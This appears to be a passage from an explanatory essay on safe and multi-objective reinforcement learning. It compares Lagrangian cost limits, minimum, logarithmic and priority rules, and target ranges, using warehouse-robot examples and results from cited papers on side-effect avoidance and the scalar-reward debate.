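A limit of zero causes a similar problem even if the agent can meet it. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so C − d is never below zero and λ can rise but not fall. An agent that makes many mistakes early in training keeps the high penalty for the rest of the run. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward in Safety Gym with the limit lowered from 25 to 0. The paper attributes this to unstable training, but λ's inability to fall may be part of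 the reason.

Training can still be unsafe even if the final policy meets its limit. The warehouse robot breaks its limit in each of the first eight rounds, starting with an hour of fast driving. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that Lagrangian methods often break the limit during training, so they may be unsuitable where safety matters from the start. Designers can avoid most of this harm by training in simulation or starting with a high λ.

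### Averages and rare disasters

A policy can meet a limit on its average cost and still cause occasional disasters. If nine answers from a chatbot each have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of +15, the average is −3, which satisfies Safe RLHF's stricter limit.

*Saute RL* shows how far the cost of some episodes can exceed the average. The table gives the results for a simulated car that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The last two columns show the cost that 90% and 99% of episodes did not exceed.

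| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90% of episodes | 99% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian limit on the average | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit on the average cost, one episode in ten still had a cost of at least 51, about three times the average. The other two methods address these bad episodes directly. One limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The other, Sauté, adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations so that it can try to stay within budget in every episode. Both were far safer, with little loss in task score.

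Even Sauté's figures are consistent with rare, serious failures. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, but the average cost was 0.22, so the remaining episodes must have averaged at least 22.

Very rare harms are harder to limit because the agent has to cause them before λ can respond. Suppose the robot has a serious accident about once every 1,000 hours, ten times as often as the warehouse allows, and the designers update λ every 100 hours. About nine updates in ten will follow a period without an accident, so λ will usually fall even though the robot is exceeding the limit. Limiting a frequent behavior that leads to accidents, such as driving fast near people, is more practical. This brings back a kind of speeding term, but with a limit the manager can explain.

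### Costs without a limit

A limit on one cost does nothing about the others. Once the warehouse drops the speeding term, the robot speeds for two minutes an hour on average. If speeding frightens the staff, they are worse off than under the original weights. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want, because designers can forget a cost or define it badly.

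They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that costs may be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both tasks. This is a sensible reason to build a library of tested costs. Such a library doesn't help with a harm nobody has thought of, which has a weight of zero under either approach.

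If the warehouse's operators remember to account for the staff, they can add a second limit of one minute of speeding an hour. The robot then drives at medium speed a quarter of the time and slowly otherwise. It makes 11 deliveries and has 0.15 collisions an hour. The weight on speeding settles at 1, and the weight on collisions falls to zero because collisions are now below their limit.

### No reason to do better than the limit

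With a limit of 0.2 collisions an hour, the warehouse robot collides that often, although it could halve the rate by always driving slowly. This happens because λ, the weight on collisions, falls while the rate is below the limit, until riskier driving gives the robot a higher total reward.

Ray and colleagues regard this as an advantage, arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point below which further reductions don't make the system meaningfully safer. This is true of vibration, for example, once it is too weak to damage a parcel. The argument is much less convincing for collisions, because preventing one more always spares someone an injury or a repair.

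Designers can keep the limit and also put a fixed collision penalty in the reward, but the penalty changes the robot's behavior only if it exceeds 20. With a fixed penalty of 5, λ settles at 15 instead of 20 and the robot behaves as before. With a penalty of 25, the warehouse's own estimate, the robot always drives slowly and has 0.1 collisions an hour, and λ falls to zero. If the warehouse later adds the punctuality bonus, a penalty of 25 is no longer enough to keep the robot slow. Collisions then rise above the limit, and λ climbs to 10 to compensate.

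## Combining objectives so that none can be traded away

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. A cost limit prevents this, but only if the designer can say in advance how much loss is acceptable. The designer can also change the formula that combines the objectives. The earlier policies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are a useful test for a new formula, because no positive weights in a weighted sum select (4, 4).

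### Minimum, logarithm and priority order

The minimum rule scores a policy by its worst objective. The logarithmic rule adds up ln(1 + x) over all objectives, where x is the score on each one, so each further unit of an objective adds less to the total. A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, ranks policies on one objective and uses the next only to break ties. With a threshold of 4 on the top objective, all scores of 4 or more count as tied.

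| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 10 | 8 | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Sum of ln(1 + x) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.22 | (4, 4) |
| Strict priority | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | (10, 0) |
| Priority with a threshold of 4 | 4, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | (4, 4) |

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* explains that an agent can either combine its scores into a single value or compare the lists of scores directly. The minimum and the logarithm give a single value, while a priority order compares lists.

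The minimum rule allows no trades, so it ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 1,000), which few designers would want. The logarithmic rule allows trades, but as one objective falls, each further loss requires a larger gain in the other to offset it. The rule can still select a policy that neglects an objective entirely. If the policy (10, 0) improved to (24, 0), it would tie with (4, 4), and with any further improvement the rule would select it.

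Compromises between the minimum and the plain sum are called soft maximin. One version keeps ln(1 + x) for scores above zero but uses 1 − e^(−x) for scores below zero, so a score of −5 counts as −147, and no realistic gain elsewhere could make up for it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of the minimum whose sharpness is set by α. For example, we can average the scores after weighting each by e^(−α × score). When α is zero, this is the ordinary average, which ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). The ranking reverses when α is above about 0.04.

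Most of these rules are more sensitive to units than a weighted sum is. Multiplying every score by the same factor never changes which policy a weighted sum selects, but it can change the logarithmic rule's choice. If we record both objectives in tens, the policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The logarithmic rule now gives each extreme policy 0.69 and the balanced one 0.67, so the balanced policy loses. The minimum compares objectives with each other, so they need a common unit. It ranks (4, 4) above (3, 9), but if we record only the second objective in tens, it ranks (3, 0.9) above (4, 0.4). A threshold must be converted when its objective's units change, and only the strict priority order is unaffected by units.

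### One episode or the long-run average

The designer must also decide what to apply the formula to. The table compares the balanced policy with the earlier coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which averages (5, 5).

| Rule | Always (4, 4) | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the averages | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Average of each episode's logarithmic score | 3.22 | 2.40 |
| Minimum of the averages | 4 | 5 |
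| Average of each episode's minimum | 4 | 0 |

The mixture does better when judged on averages, which is the right test for the earlier mine example, but worse when each episode is judged separately, which is the right test for the drug example.

A third option is to apply the formula at each time step, but this is usually a mistake. Suppose an episode has ten steps and each policy earns its score evenly across them. The policy (10, 0) earns one unit of the first objective per step, for a total of 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. The balanced policy earns 0.4 of each objective per step, for a total of 20 × ln 1.4, or 6.73. The agent therefore learns to specialise, because diminishing returns don't carry over from one step to the next. The mistake is easy to make because most training code expects a reward at every step.

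A designer can avoid it by making the reward at each step equal to the change in the episode's score so far. With totals of (4, 0), another unit of the first objective adds a reward of ln 6 − ln 5, or 0.18, while a first unit of the second adds ln 2, or 0.69. Over the episode, these rewards add up to the correct final score.

The agent then needs to know its running totals, because the value of an action depends on what the agent has already collected. Researchers usually add the totals to the agent's observations. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) identifies a drawback of this approach, which is that the agent still needs the reward signal after deployment. If a warehouse used special equipment to count a robot's collisions during training, it would have to keep that equipment running in service, or the robot would lose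 track of its totals.

Learning can also go wrong if the agent estimates each objective separately and applies the formula to the estimates. The policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie at 2.40, so an agent may switch between them while it learns. Its estimates then drift towards (5, 5), which scores 3.58 under the formula, although no episode produces that result. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of problem value function interference.

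### Tests on agents that should avoid side effects

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) treats side effects as a separate objective and examines several non-linear ways to combine it with the task objective, using four small grid games.

In two of the games, the agent carries bottles along a row of squares and may drop one whenever it holds two. Dropped bottles break in one version, but the agent can pick them up in the other. In a third game, the quickest route leads through doors, which the agent should close behind it. In the fourth, as in Gallego's box game, the agent permanently pushes a box into a corner if it takes the quick route, but can undo the push if it takes a slower one.

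In later experiments on these games, agents trained for 5,000 episodes under different rules, with 100 repetitions of each setting. The agents received one score for the task and another for side effects. A score hidden from the agents subtracted points for damage left at the end. The priority rule put side effects first, up to a threshold, and the task second. The table shows the hidden score after training.

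| Game | Equal weights | Side effects weighted 100 times | Logarithmic rule | Priority with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

The logarithmic rule here was the soft maximin version with an exponential penalty for losses. It clearly beat equal weights in two games but mostly failed in the box game. If every run in that game ended at either −4 or 40, only about 19% found the careful route.

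The priority rule did well in all four games, but so did a weighted sum with a weight of 100 on side effects. These results don't show that the priority rule can do anything a good weight can't. The priority rule also didn't save the designers the work of tuning, because they had fitted its threshold to these games.

This dependence showed when the experimenters recorded side effects in units ten times larger. The priority rule's score fell from 36.0 to 27.6 with breakable bottles, from 43 to 25 with doors, and from 40 to −4 with the box, probably because harm that had exceeded the threshold now fell within it. Rescaling the task reward by up to 100 times in either direction made almost no difference to the priority rule, which considers the task only after side effects. The logarithmic rule was less robust, and its score with unbreakable bottles fell from 43.6 to 33.2 when the task reward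 was multiplied by 100.

The threshold also slowed learning. In the breakable bottles game, some agents stopped improving after about 2,000 episodes and caught up only around episode 4,000. They were still trying random actions, so any attempt to finish the task carried more risk than the threshold allowed. Averaged over all of training, the priority rule scored 1.8 in this game and the logarithmic rule scored 6.5. If an agent has to learn in the real world, where every bottle broken during training matters, this difference may be more important than the final score.

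### When the top priority leaves nothing for the rest

A strict priority order has no threshold to tune, so it suits a designer who wants an agent to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) develop two kinds of training method for this case.

In one approach, the agent estimates each action's long-term reward on each objective. It keeps the actions whose estimate on the top objective is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by the next objective. Without the tolerance, tiny errors in the estimates would break every tie, and the lower objectives would never affect the choice.

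Small concessions within the tolerance τ add up over many steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 collisions per decision could therefore allow up to 5 extra collisions in total, with later ones counting for less. The method is certain to find the exact priority order only if τ is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, which designers usually can't know beforehand.

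The other method first improves the top objective, then improves the next one while holding the first near the level it reached. This resembles training with a cost limit, except that the designer doesn't choose the limit.

Skalse and colleagues compared both methods with three algorithms that enforce limits, running each ten times in three simulations. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region. The priority methods were all fairly safe, and one earned about as much reward as agents trained without a safety objective.

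The second simulation was a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent was moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. The safest algorithm was a priority method that earned no reward. Two other priority methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the limit-based algorithms. The agent that earned no reward may have failed to learn, or it may have followed the priority order correctly. If every route to the goal carries some risk of drifting onto an unsafe square, a strict priority order would keep the agent from setting out, just as it would keep the warehouse robot parked.

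In the third simulation, a busy intersection, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions. All of them crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, though they got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues say that the priority methods "fail gracefully" here because they improve the second objective when the first is too hard. That is sensible if the first objective is a preference, but if it is a safety requirement, the designer would probably rather be told that training has failed than receive a car that reaches its destination more often and crashes as much as before.

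A threshold on the top priority keeps the robot from staying parked, because once the robot meets the threshold, it can earn reward for other objectives. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers works similarly, since a correct answer can earn more by being short. If a threshold is out of reach, an agent trained with a priority order still aims to get as close as it can, whereas the weight in a Lagrangian method may grow until training collapses.

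### Objectives with a target range

A designer can also cap the reward from an objective once there is enough of it. Suppose the courier company needs only ten deliveries, so its reward counts at most ten. The collision weight is still 1, when it should be 10.

| | Deliveries | Collisions | Original proxy | Deliveries capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy B | 14 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

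The cap makes the robot prefer policy A, although the collision weight is still wrong. Any positive collision weight would now be enough to make it prefer A, because the extra deliveries no longer add reward. But the cap must be low enough. With a cap of 13, policy B scores 11 and the robot prefers it again.

Some quantities can also be too high, such as a room's temperature or a patient's glucose. For these, the designer sets a range and penalises any distance outside it. Squaring the distance penalises one large deviation more than several smaller ones that add up to the same distance. If one quantity is 20 units outside its range, the penalty is 400, but if two quantities are each 10 units outside, the total penalty is 200. Without squaring, the penalty is 20 in both cases.

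A target range gives the agent no reason to overshoot, but the agent may not learn this. The prompted language models overshot their targets even as their rewards fell, though they had not been trained on those rewards.

Capping an objective's value can make agents miss good opportunities. In another grid game, agents had to balance food, drink and gold. Under a rule whose value levels off completely, they spent only 40 of 5,000 steps collecting gold, even when it was worth 16 times its original value. Under the soft maximin rule, whose value keeps rising slowly, they spent 258 steps on gold and gave up only a little food and drink. A ceiling is therefore best for objectives where exceeding it brings no benefit.

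*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) goes further and looks for policies that meet several targets on average without maximising anything. Like any rule applied to averages, these targets need care because extreme outcomes can cancel out. For example, a heating system that keeps a room at 0 degrees half the time and 40 degrees the other half meets an average target of 20.

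### Is one reward enough?

The dispute behind these rules is whether a single number can express what we want. In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise a reward expressed as one number. They argued that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also preferred one general method to separate methods for special cases. Even a simple reward could demand great ability in a rich world. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. An agent must also eventually choose one action, so it has to settle its trade-offs somehow, which supports their view.

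Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but not for general intelligence. Weighted sums miss balanced policies like (4, 4), and no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argue that a list of rewards, rather than a single reward, is the more general form, since a single reward is a list with one entry.

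Their best argument is that when people change their priorities, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has seen only a total has to learn again. Separate objectives also let an overseer see which trade-off led to a bad decision and what a different one would have produced.

Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument is weaker. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a machine that turns all resources into paperclips. But an agent with two unlimited objectives, pebbles and paperclips, would be no safer. To be safer, the agent's objectives have to include the things people care about, and a rule has to keep the agent from trading them away.

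*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including random mixtures of histories. It shows that, under its assumptions, maximising a single reward that depends only on the latest experience can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
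| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience |

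The logarithmic rule breaks independence when we apply it to averages. It rates (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, but mixing each evenly with (0, 10) turns the first into an average of (5, 5), which scores 3.58, and leaves the second at (0, 10), which scores 2.40. A strict priority order breaks continuity. It puts (4, 5) above (4, 4) and (4, 4) above (0, 10), but adding any chance of (0, 10) to (4, 5) lowers the first average below 4, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as (4, 4). Bowling and colleagues show that cost limits can break both conditions.

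The logarithmic rule meets the first four conditions when it applies to each episode. It breaks only the fifth, because a unit of either objective is equally valuable at the start but not after the agent has collected four units of the first. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the running totals, as in the rewards of 0.18 and 0.69. A scalar reward can therefore select (4, 4), so the example from Vamplew and colleagues counts against weighted sums but not against all scalar rewards.

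A designer who wants every episode to be acceptable can keep an ordinary training algorithm and give it a non-linear reward and the running total for each objective. A designer who cares about averages, or about limits on them, needs a method that can adjust the weights and mix policies, because no fixed reward expresses that goal. Strict priority is less of a problem in any one small task, since a large enough weight on the top objective has the same effect, but how large depends on the task. A weight above 1 is enough to favour (10, 0) over (0, 10), but the weight must exceed 100 to favour (10, 0) over (0, 1,000).

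*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no suitable reward. For small, fully known environments, it gives designers efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or detect that none exists. For example, suppose an agent may take either of two actions in each of two situations, but must not take the same action in both. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, each action is optimal in each situation, so the forbidden combinations are optimal too. Letting the agent remember its earlier choice solves this problem.

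Even when a single number is enough in theory, Vamplew and colleagues give a practical reason to keep the objectives separate. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that estimates each objective separately could detect its uncertainty about the right trade-off and ask a person or shut down, but only if its designers had included animal safety among the objectives.
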